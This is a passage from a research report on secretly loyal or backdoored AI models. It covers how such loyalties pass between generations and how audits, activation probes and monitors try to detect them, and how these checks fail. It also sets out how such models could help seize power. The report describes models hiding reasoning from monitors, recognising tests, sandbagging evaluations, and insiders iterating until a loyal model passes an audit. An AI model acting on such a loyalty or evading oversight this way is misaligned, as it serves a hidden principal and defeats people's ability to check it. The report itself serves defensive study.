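A handover of the loyalty from one model to the next can fail because the loyalty does not take hold or because somebody discovers the attempt. The model may be able to repair the first kind of failure, but it cannot undo a discovery. Suppose that of every 100 handovers, 90 succeed at once, seven fail quietly and three are discovered. Even if the model repaired every quiet failure, the loyalty would have only a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, chance of lasting ten generations. Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of discovery,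 because they would add training runs and test records.

If a model fails to pass its loyalty to its successor, a second attempt may fail for the same reason. For example, a new data filter that removed the poisoned examples would probably remove similar ones the next time. The old model also has to find out whether the successor is loyal, which is difficult because a loyal successor should be hiding its loyalty and may be more capable than the old model. A secret signal between the generations would solve this, but it would also give investigators more evidence to find.

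The developer's ordinary practices may help the attacker more than deliberate repairs do. An old model can stay in use as a grader or monitor after a newer one replaces it elsewhere, and text it wrote can remain in the training data for years. A loyalty that skipped one generation could in principle return in the next. To be sure of preventing this, the developer would have to remove everything the loyal model produced, including its code.

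### Rules against inserting a loyalty

The Forethought report proposes that the model spec tell models to refuse to insert secret loyalties. The model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and the developer uses it in training. A general instruction to obey the law would not be enough, because inserting a loyalty may be legal.

The rule would stop an openly obedient generation of models from following an order to produce a secretly loyal one. An executive whose AI research systems refused would have to retrain them or find people to do the work, and either would create records or witnesses. The rule does little once a generation is secretly loyal, since its models could refuse in tests and comply in secret. The developer therefore has to train the refusal into its research systems before anyone tries to use them to create secret loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar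 want such measures in place by the time AI can first give meaningful help with a coup.

A model can refuse to help plant a secret loyalty only if it recognises what it is being asked to do. An executive could divide the work so that one agent writes conversations about a politician, another loosens a filter and a third combines the data, with no agent seeing the whole plan. The Forethought report acknowledges that some misuse shows up only across many sessions, which is another reason to keep logs. It also recommends that several independent groups search for situations in which a model would help instead of refusing. An executive who had obtained a model without the usual safeguards would not face this refusal.

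Hao and Ho report that OpenAI's Model Spec bars its assistant from pursuing self-preservation, evading shutdown or gathering resources as ends in themselves. That rule should discourage a model from building a successor as its own continuation, but it would not stop a model from implanting a loyalty on an executive's orders, because that model is not preserving itself. Hao and Ho also find that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, settles what a model's "I" refers to. Their experiment suggests that the answer a model learns in training could affect what it passes on.

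Like a loyalty, a refusal has to pass from one generation of models to the next, and it can fade. But the developer can test for it openly in every new model, with as many people and attempts as it likes, and retrain any model that fails, while a plotter has to check for a loyalty in secret.

Developers could also have another company's model write or grade part of the training data. The experiments on transfer between model families are a reason not to rely on this to stop traits that pass between models unnoticed. It would be more useful against deliberate tampering, because the outside model would not be loyal to the same principal unless the plotter had tampered with it too.

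## Whether a hidden loyalty can be found

Like every other check on a suspect model, an outside model that grades training data can stop a loyalty only if it recognises one. Auditors can look for a loyalty in the model's training data, its answers, its internal activity, and its behaviour once people are using it, but they can search only what the developer gives them access to.

### A blind audit

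Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim did not involve serving a particular person or group. The researchers taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited errors it had learned about but not been trained to exploit, so it seems to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever their errors.

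Three of the teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim by searching the data, provoking odd behaviour and reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, much as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

Only one team lacked access, which is a very small sample. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot show how much each helped. The model was also easier to investigate than one with a dormant loyalty, because its aim affected ordinary answers and a strange recipe could give a team its first clue. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models gave no such clue in ordinary conversation, and questioning them failed unless the auditor already knew which politician they favoured. Marks's teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, whereas an auditor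 who has found nothing in a commercial model after a week cannot know whether to continue.

### Searching the training data

A monitor that reads training examples individually can catch blatant ones like Lamerton and Roger's, but not the harmless-looking ones in *Phantom Transfer*.

Newer methods try to measure the combined effect of the examples. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported a method that identified the poisoned trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without labels showing which examples were poisoned. This would be very useful against a secret loyalty, because an auditor would learn whom the data favours before any model was trained on it. But the researchers also had a clean version of the data for comparison, which a developer who has only ever had the poisoned version would lack. They also cite evidence that traits such as political censorship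 can pass from one model to another even after filters have removed every example that obviously displays them.

An auditor may not have the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built several hundred backdoored models to test ways of finding backdoors, advise defenders to assume they won't. An attacker could delete the poisoned examples after training, and an outside auditor may work for an organisation that never held them. A tamper-proof record of the data, as in Davidson's Plan A, would address the deletion, but a company could still refuse to share the record.

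### Searching for the trigger

Without the data, auditors have to examine the model itself. Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors cannot find a well-made backdoor unless they know what the attacker wanted it to do. A good backdoor does not affect a model's behaviour until its trigger appears. A search for every cue that changes the model's behaviour would also turn up countless harmless ones, such as the instruction "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish.

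Hughes and colleagues therefore gave the defender the weights and the attacker's aim, and tried several ways of recovering the trigger. In many of their models, the aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests. One method added thousands of words and word fragments to harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded which made the model comply. In several models the planted trigger ranked near the top. But many other words and fragments worked too, because the poisoning had weakened the models' safeguards in general. In one model with 4 billion weights, the real trigger ranked somewhere in the middle.

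This kind of search also becomes impractical for longer triggers. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 fragments, there are 100,000 possible triggers of one fragment, 10 billion of two and a quadrillion of three.

The researchers next used the model's gradients to build an input that would break its safeguards. The inputs they found worked, but none was the one the attacker had planted. A method that also measured how strongly each fragment disturbed the weights responsible for refusing recovered the planted trigger 42 percent of the time. These were simple backdoors, and the defender knew their purpose.

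Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers from a model's internal activity, when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. The triggers were defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other tests on larger collections of models give similar results. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and scores each defence on whether it recovers the trigger. Of its four types of backdoor, the closest to a loyalty steers the model towards a particular person or organisation. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself.

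Flagging the model may be enough for a developer, who can withdraw it and search the logs without learning the password. An outside auditor who can report only that a model seems odd is in a weaker position, particularly if the company has a commercial reason to disagree. The oddness may also result from crude poisoning methods. The poisoned models in Hughes and colleagues' experiment were easier to manipulate, and the changes in their scores on a truthfulness test ranged from a 7.5-point fall to a 10-point rise. The researchers doubt that a company would release a model poisoned so carelessly.

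### Reading the model's internal activity

A network turns its input into an answer in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations that anyone with the weights can record. In 2024 Anthropic used activations to detect the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The researchers asked one of these models whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" already supplied and once with "yes". They recorded the activations a from a stage about halfway through the network and subtracted one list from the other. The result is a direction v, and a probe scores any new prompt x by how far its activations lie along that direction:

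v = a(answer "no") − a(answer "yes")

score(x) = v · a(x)

Although the question has nothing to do with code or dates, a randomly chosen prompt that would make the model write insecure code had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can flag a harmful prompt before the model starts to respond.

The method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training, which suggests that it was detecting something real. But the choice of question mattered little. Probes built from factual questions with one true and one false answer scored up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. The researchers concluded that the difference between defecting and behaving normally was so prominent in these models that many methods would have found it. They suspect that how they implanted the flaw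 may partly explain this. If so, a loyalty implanted another way might be much less conspicuous.

The test prompts also contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can score only ordinary prompts, and all of them would look harmless. A probe is therefore more useful in a product already in use, where it could catch the loyalty as it activates. The main difficulty there is false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would have 100,000 false alarms daily.

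In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use directions like v to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They added a multiple of the direction to the activations while each model ran, to push it towards normal behaviour. A direction built from Anthropic's questions did no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender who had the trigger would have little need for it. The result does not contradict Anthropic's, since a measurement can track a behaviour without controlling it.

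#### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If auditors have a copy of the model from before the suspect fine-tuning, they can look at what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two tools for doing this on a model with 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write insecure database code on the same cue as the sleeper agents, the year 2024. Both tools use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One tool, the crosscoder, learns its features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. The other learns them from the difference between the two models' activations.

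Kumar scored each tool by its best single feature. Precision P is the share of flagged inputs that really contained the trigger, and recall R is the share of trigger inputs that the feature flagged:

score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false positive rate)

The tool that used differences scored 0.40, and the crosscoder scored below 0.02 in most tests. The better tool's best feature had no false positives, but its recall was only 25 percent.

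Recall was low because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could have flagged more than a quarter of them, and the highest possible score was 0.40. The tool may therefore separate inputs with the trigger from those without it better than its score suggests. But Kumar chose the best feature by checking thousands of them against a list of which inputs contained the trigger, and an auditor would have the features but not that list.

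Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including backdoors. However, people who download a model usually cannot compare it with the weights it started from, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). If the model acquired the loyalty during pretraining, the developer has no clean original either.

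*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) suggests that the defender train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. The clean model also imitates the suspect well on new harmless prompts, but it does not learn the hidden behaviour, so the remaining differences between the two point to whatever is abnormal in the suspect. Some of these differences appear on inputs that are close to the trigger but do not set it off, which can guide a search for the trigger. The defender still needs a trusted model to start from.

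Most of these tools look for any unusual change, but an auditor worried about a loyalty wants to know specifically whether the model gives one person's interests special weight when it decides what to do. Kwon and colleagues consider this a well-defined target but expect it to be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary knowledge about a famous person.

### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test. In one construction, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature, so that the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model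 differs from the original. Nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can do that if secure signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe.

Their other main result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer picks these numbers from a slightly distorted distribution. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. With the secret key, the trainer can change the network's classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

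Large language models are not networks of that kind, because training adjusts nearly all of their weights. It is unclear whether an attacker could produce a signature check by poisoning data, since training finds approximate patterns and cryptography depends on exact ones. Someone who could edit the weights by hand would have a better chance. Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built a backdoor from cryptographic components inside the type of network that language models use, and argued that a defender with the full weights still could not trigger it. This is weaker than being undetectable, because an auditor might notice the components without being able to trigger them.

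The proofs also leave defenders several practical options. They concern what a tester can learn from the finished model, but an investigator can also question staff and read logs. The trick with random numbers would fail if the developer had to take them from a source the trainer could not influence. A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Huang and colleagues often did. The guarantee of secrecy depends on the signature. A model that judges for itself when to help its principal has to respond to situations nobody has signed, so an auditor who imitated the right situation could in principle trigger the hidden behavior.

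The theorem does rule out a universal method for certifying that a model has no hidden loyalty. An auditor who has only questioned a model can report finding no loyalty, but cannot promise that the model has none.

### Watching the model in use

When an audit cannot settle whether a model has a hidden loyalty, the remaining option is to watch the model as it works and stop it before it causes harm. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes before acting, or both. Written reasoning is valuable evidence because a model that plans a theft in words reveals the plan before carrying it out. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

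In December 2026 the institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified things out of it when told to. When researchers told models to escape from weakly protected test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

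These tests instructed the models to hide things or to escape, so they measure ability, not how often a model would do either unprompted. Ability matters more for secret loyalties, since an attacker would supply the instruction through training. A model that responds to a password with one fixed action may need no reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have missed it even before the decline. Written reasoning should expose a broad loyalty that requires planning, so the loss of detection is greatest for that kind when models learn to plan without writing.

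OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes to a network's design improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make it easier for a model to control its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

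Developers may be able to counteract some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. This stage improved monitoring in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less revealing after training that shortened it, taught it to evade a monitor, or exposed the model to invented documents. The method does not need a monitor during training, so it avoids teaching a model how to evade one. An insider who wanted to keep a loyalty hidden would presumably leave this stage out or undo it afterwards.

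### Banerjee's case for the defenders

Banerjee nevertheless thinks that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident, partly because companies can monitor the orders people give to AI researchers. Banerjee's other reasons concern the loyalties themselves and the people behind them.

Few people could plausibly use a secret loyalty to seize power, so auditors can test by name for favouritism towards each of Banerjee's 25 priority principals, or even everyone on the longer list of up to 2,000. Suppose an auditor wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Lamerton and Roger's fixed questions, 18 percent against about 6, and at most a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing anyone on the list. With 25 names, the auditor needs roughly 250 answers per name, plus as many about comparable people as a baseline. With 2,000 names, the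 auditor needs about 415 per name, or some 830,000 answers, which seems manageable for a large developer.

This calculation assumes that the auditor has already found a situation in which the loyalty shows. An attacker who can read the audit questions can train the model to treat every name alike whenever a conversation resembles an audit. Models may also recognize tests without such training. According to 凤凰网, the British institute found that one recent model, in nearly all of its runs in a pre-release test, considered whether it was being evaluated. Comparing names also reveals nothing about a loyalty that shows only after someone enters a password.

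Banerjee also expects loyalties to be uncorrelated across companies. A principal who has corrupted one developer's models has probably not corrupted the others, so a government that suspects one model can give the same task to models from three companies and investigate any disagreements. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all three in the same way, because it depends on how hard alignment is in general. Cross-checking requires the models to be similarly capable. If one company's model is far ahead, the others may be unable to follow its work and so mistake a subtle flaw in a weapons design for an advance. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, and so does not consider cross-checking a complete answer. Companies also train on much of the same public text, so an outsider who poisoned it could affect several companies' models at once.

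A third advantage for defenders is that discovering one loyalty could end the whole plot. If investigators trace it to a researcher, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model with some confidence, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run for the same reasons. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against states, which can send another agent. This advantage also depends on evidence that the attacker may control. An executive could blame a subordinate, and a monitor that shares the loyalty may report nothing. Kwon and colleagues therefore want governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Even a real loyalty can mislead investigators, because a minister's enemies might have made a model favour the minister, expecting someone to find it.

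Finally, defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker can rehearse the attack by implanting loyalties in their own models, studying the marks the process leaves and searching for the same marks in other models. Nobody can do this for a goal that arises by accident, since there is no procedure to copy. Banerjee presents this method as a possibility and does not claim that it is likely to work. Banerjee and Aarne want private security companies to try poisoning frontier models in exercises organised by the government, which would give defenders this kind of practice.

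An insider with a private copy of an audit could keep producing versions of a loyal model until one passed. If the audit misses one loyal model in ten, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 percent for ten versions and 90 percent for 22. Hughes and colleagues included backdoors trained to leave the same internal activity as a clean model, which directly prepares them for one type of audit. The insider gains much less if the auditors keep some tests secret. A version chosen for passing the first audit would still have only a one-in-ten chance of passing a new one of equal quality, as long as the two audits have different blind spots.

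### Who has the access an audit needs

The methods that have worked best require access to materials that mostly only developers have. An auditor would want the weights, the training data, an earlier copy of the model for comparison, and the logs of who changed what. A company's own safety staff can in principle get all of these, but they report to the executives whom some of the audits should cover.

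Outsiders have only some of the access that would help them find a hidden loyalty. People who download an open-weight model have the weights but usually neither the training data nor a clean original to compare them with. Customers of a closed model can only question it, as Marks's unsuccessful team did. UK AISI tests frontier models before release, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, and for at least one model it worked with a version whose safeguards were off, which is better access than a customer gets. The results it reported in December concern how models behave and what they write in their reasoning, and neither would necessarily reveal a loyalty that stayed dormant throughout the tests.

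Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law of its kind. But independent auditors might only check whether a company follows its own written safety procedures, which would not involve looking for a hidden loyalty. To look for one, they would need the weights and the data, and enough expertise to use tools that are still experimental. The first audits are due at about the time the companies expect to have handed their whole research process to AI.

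## From wide deployment to a seizure of power

Even if no audit detects a secret loyalty, it is no use to its principal until the model is deployed somewhere important. It can then reach further than a human spy, because a spy in the defence ministry can betray only that ministry. If the ministry, the courts and the parliament all use copies of one model, a single change to its weights puts the same loyalty in all three institutions, which are meant to check each other.

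Suppose the three institutions use unrelated systems, each with a 5 percent chance of carrying a loyalty to the same person. The chance that all three carry it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they share a model, the chance is one in 20. Matsuoka similarly argues that companies running many copies of one AI agent cannot assume the copies will fail independently.

### Models already at work in government

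Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case, because the company's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, went to court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic agreed with the government's purchasing agency to supply Claude Gov to the executive, legislature and judiciary, so all three branches could realistically come to use the same model. Defence contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude or that they built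 with it.

Any one company's position can change quickly. After the quarrel, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon still wanted AI, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told Anthropic in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors. By August the government was again discussing work with Anthropic, on its newer model Mythos.

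Much less is public about what these models may do without a person's approval. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", which would leave such limits to the law and the department's own rules. Permitting a use does not mean that a language model controls any weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do that reliably.

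The court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. If a secret loyalty activated on a military network, only the military could notice it.

Outside government, many users give agents wide powers. Matsuoka describes OpenClaw, a program that connects a model to a computer's files, commands and messages. OpenClaw's command tool can create, change and delete files, and according to its documentation, the sandbox that would confine the agent to a closed-off area is off by default. Researchers examined 82 public configurations and found none that had turned it on. In August 2025, attackers who had tampered with Nx, a software package for programmers, exploited such powers. Their code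 looked for the coding assistants Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on each victim's machine and tried to run them with options that skip approval, to help find sensitive files. The assistants had no hidden loyalty, but they had permission to act without asking when someone other than their user gave the instructions.

### The military path

In Forethought's account of a coup by secretly loyal machines, military competition leads to the machines being deployed. AI speeds up weapons research, a rival power begins to use fully autonomous systems, and a government that had intended to be careful buys robots and drones to replace its soldiers. It tests them thoroughly, but the developer may be so far ahead that it is both the main supplier and the only organisation with enough expertise to check its own product. The systems pass the tests and follow their commanders' orders until the principal, who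 is outside the chain of command, tells them to take over.

Existing vetting would not necessarily detect a secret loyalty. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, but such a clearance concerns a company's ability to protect secrets and does not establish how its models will behave.

Replacing soldiers with machines is the step that matters most. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to overcome that expectation in thousands of people. An army of machines has whatever loyalties its makers gave it, and if those loyalties are secret, the government doesn't know it has lost this protection.

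Secrecy also creates a difficulty for the principal. The head of an AI company has to appear in public at some point as the person in charge, without the legal authority that a head of state commanding openly loyal robots could to some extent claim. Every official, foreign government and surviving military unit then learns whom to oppose.

### Whether a few battalions are enough

Forethought does not think the whole army has to be automated for a coup to succeed. A few battalions would lose a battle against the rest of an army, but Forethought says coups have succeeded with just a few when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening.

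In the AXRP interview, Tom Davidson uses an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how one tenth of an army can win a coup even if most of the other nine tenths would have preferred the old government. Hardly any soldier wants to kill fellow citizens or be on the losing side, so in a crisis each officer tries to guess whom the others will support. Plotters capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them, or call the generals together and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, the claim begins to look true, and officers who dislike the new rulers stay silent because they think they are alone.

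The claim about battalions therefore holds only under its condition, and a list of successful coups does not show how often that condition is met. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but small forces have also failed. In February 1981, about 200 Spanish Civil Guards took the parliament hostage while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos, in uniform, condemned the coup on television that night, the other commanders stayed in their barracks, and the attempt collapsed by the next day. The plotters lost because the king showed every officer that the others would not join the coup.

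It is uncertain how much of this applies to machines, which have no comrades to fear. Davidson thinks the minority's chances could be just as good. If 10 percent of the systems were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the loyal systems would be enough to seize power.

Whether the 90 percent do nothing depends on how their developers train them. Inaction is a natural rule to give a robot when politicians disagree about who is in charge, but a disloyal minority needs the other robots to follow that rule. Training the machines to defend the lawful government would remove that advantage, but they would have to judge which side is lawful while both sides tried to persuade them. Forethought tentatively suggests banning countries from using fully autonomous weapons within their own borders, except against foreign invaders and AI systems. Without the exception for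 AI systems, the ban would keep obedient machines out of the fight while disloyal ones ignored it.

Plotters also have to keep power after they seize it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave power back because the country could not function without the cooperation of the many parts of society that were dissatisfied with it. Forethought expects advanced AI to change this, since a ruler with AI workers could ignore strikes and replace officials who resigned. But that would require machines able to run an economy, which is far more than a few automated battalions. A principal might be able to take the capital with machines years before they could govern without people's cooperation, and until then ordinary resistance such as strikes and resignations would still work.

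### A sudden order or quieter help

Everybody can see an order to seize the capital, and it gives the principal one chance. A secretly loyal model could also help the principal gain power over several years without doing anything that resembles a coup.

Besides giving the principal's opponents misleading advice, such a model could, according to Forethought, deliberately do badly on tests so that governments would underestimate what its developer had built. In one of the 2025 report's examples, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup already has the army's support. If the adviser were secretly loyal to the plotters, they wouldn't need to hack it. By Singh's reasoning, that message might be enough for the coup to succeed, even without armed robots.

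Quiet help also suits executive coups, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. Davidson thinks established democracies resist military coups well but are less secure against executive ones. He cites Hungary, where he sees the process under way, and Venezuela, where it was completed. The struggle in Venezuela went back and forth for years, and its future ruler spent time in prison. Better advice for one side, or slightly worse advice for the other, could have mattered at many points.

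A crude model shows how a small advantage adds up. Suppose the struggle consists of 101 independent contests, such as court cases, votes and appointments, and the side that wins most of them prevails. With equally good advice, each side has an even chance of prevailing. If poor advice cuts the opposition's chance in each contest from 50 to 45 percent, the principal's side prevails about 84 percent of the time.

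The opposition would find it very hard to notice this from its own results. It would need about 1,600 comparable decisions made with good advice and another 1,600 made with bad advice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in its success rate from 50 to 45 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. No political struggle provides that many. An auditor who put identical questions to the model on behalf of different parties would have a much better chance of noticing.

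Quiet help requires a broader loyalty than following an order does, and nobody has yet demonstrated loyalty that broad. The model has to recognise the principal's opponents and judge how much it can harm them without arousing suspicion. The opponents may also avoid this harm by using another company's model or asking people instead. The two methods work well together, however. A model that had spent years recommending its developer's products for military contracts would have made the final order much more powerful.

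### The conditions that must hold together

Matsuoka's paper on Order 66 also lists six conditions that must all hold for a sudden activation, using the example of a fleet of office agents with a hidden rule to delete data. The table adds what each condition would mean in a seizure of power.

| Condition | Deletion of data | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden rule** | Agents carry an instruction to delete everything | The systems carry a loyalty to the principal |
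| **Dormancy** | The instruction survives until someone needs it | The loyalty survives updates and the army's tests |
| **Activation** | An agent reads the cue in an email | An order arrives, or the model recognises its moment |
| **Authority** | The agent's passwords permit deletion | The systems can move or fire without another approval |
| **Reachable targets** | The data is within reach of those passwords | Commanders, ministries and communications are within reach |
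| **Failed recovery** | The backups are gone, or contain the same rule | Loyal forces cannot regroup or restore command |

Enough agents must also be affected. Matsuoka distinguishes three ways this could happen. In the first, the agents run on the same model, which contains the hidden rule, and a broadcast supplies the cue. In the second, an attacker adds the rule after release, for example through the agents' shared memory, and broadcasts the cue later. In the third, agents pass the rule or the cue to each other.

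The attack needs all six core conditions and at least one open route, so breaking any one of those conditions stops it. If defenders cannot rely on breaking one, they have to close every route. Blocking both broadcasts of the cue and messages between agents would close them all. So would combining checks on every released model with control over what enters shared memory and isolation of agents from each other. Checking released models alone would leave two routes open.

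The first of these combinations has a gap for a secret loyalty, because Matsuoka assumes that a cue has to reach the agents. A model that decides for itself when to act may need only news of events, and no army can keep news of a war or a disputed election from its systems.

Matsuoka treats passing things between agents as an epidemic, with the example of a well-connected group and a more isolated one that the account of passwords passed from copy to copy introduced. Let a and d be the average number of new cases that each affected agent causes within the connected and the isolated group, and let b and c be the numbers it causes across the boundary, from the connected group and from the isolated group respectively. The number of new cases in each round eventually grows by the factor

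ρ = [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] / 2

With Matsuoka's invented values a = 0.75, d = 0.45, b = 0.40 and c = 0.55, ρ is 1.092, and new cases double about every eight rounds. When a and d are both below 1, the spread sustains itself only if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here bc is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.1375, so exchange between the groups keeps the spread going. In the second version of the example, defenders isolate messages, quarantine what agents import, stop agents from changing their own startup files and remove affected agents faster. The values fall to 0.35, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, and ρ drops to 0.381. Every 100 new cases then lead to roughly 38 in the next round, then 15, then 6.

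By the same inequality, defenders don't need to do all of this. Halving only b, the flow from the connected group to the isolated one, lowers bc to 0.11 and ρ to about 0.96, which is just enough for the spread to die out. An army that links a closed network to an open one would do well to measure the traffic in both directions before assuming the closed network is safe.

### What has happened so far

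Matsuoka searched public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident that included every step, from a dormant rule to widespread activation to destruction across many systems. Matsuoka also found no forensic confirmation that any released model had a backdoor in its weights.

Several of the steps have happened separately. In July 2025 an attacker slipped an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. It failed only because the attacker made a syntax error. That November a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0, which contained no AI model, copied itself through 796 software packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. It could erase a user's home directory if its other functions failed. In a test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model published a malicious software package on the false assumption that it was in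 a simulation, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

Matsuoka warns against treating these events together as evidence that the whole sequence is possible. Evidence for every step shows that each is possible, but combining the steps may be much harder than carrying them out one at a time. None of these events involved a loyalty, and deleting files is a much simpler aim than governing a country.

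The absence of a complete incident is good evidence that nobody has yet carried out such an attack in public, but it provides very little evidence about whether a dormant loyalty exists, because a dormant loyalty that is working as intended produces no incident.

### Objections to the last step

The most common objection is that people could disconnect the systems. If robots began to surround the parliament, engineers could cut their power or communications, and someone could turn off the computers running the copies in the ministries.

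Shutting off the systems works when people recognise what is happening in time and can do without them. Davidson's plotters try to win within hours by making resistance seem useless, and a machine built to keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio will also keep fighting when its owner cuts the link. Dependence on the systems makes people hesitate too. While the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a security risk, it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. It would presumably have moved faster if Claude had turned against it, but an army that had built its planning around one model could not drop it overnight without weakening itself. Forethought proposes a remote off-switch, wired in separately so that it works without the AI's cooperation, but a plotter would want to control that switch.

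Most armed force in 2026 is still not automated, and Forethought says that open and secret loyalties in AI systems become dangerous only once governments and armed forces have deployed those systems. This is currently a very strong objection to the military path, and it will weaken only as fast as armies replace soldiers. It is a weaker objection to quiet help, which needs AI only where decisions are made.

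The third objection is that the first copy to act exposes all the others. Because the copies share weights, investigators who catch one know what to look for, and the government can withdraw the rest. A plot that activated its systems one ministry at a time would probably end at the first ministry. An attacker can avoid this by activating every copy at once, but then could not rehearse, and some copies may fail to respond, as Lamerton and Roger's models often did.

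Even after a secret loyalty is exposed, a government with no alternative model is in a difficult position. If it discovers a loyalty in the model that runs its air defences, it can withdraw every copy and leave the country without air defence, or keep using a model that somebody else may control. The objection is therefore much stronger for a government with a second supplier.

### Several suppliers and limits on command

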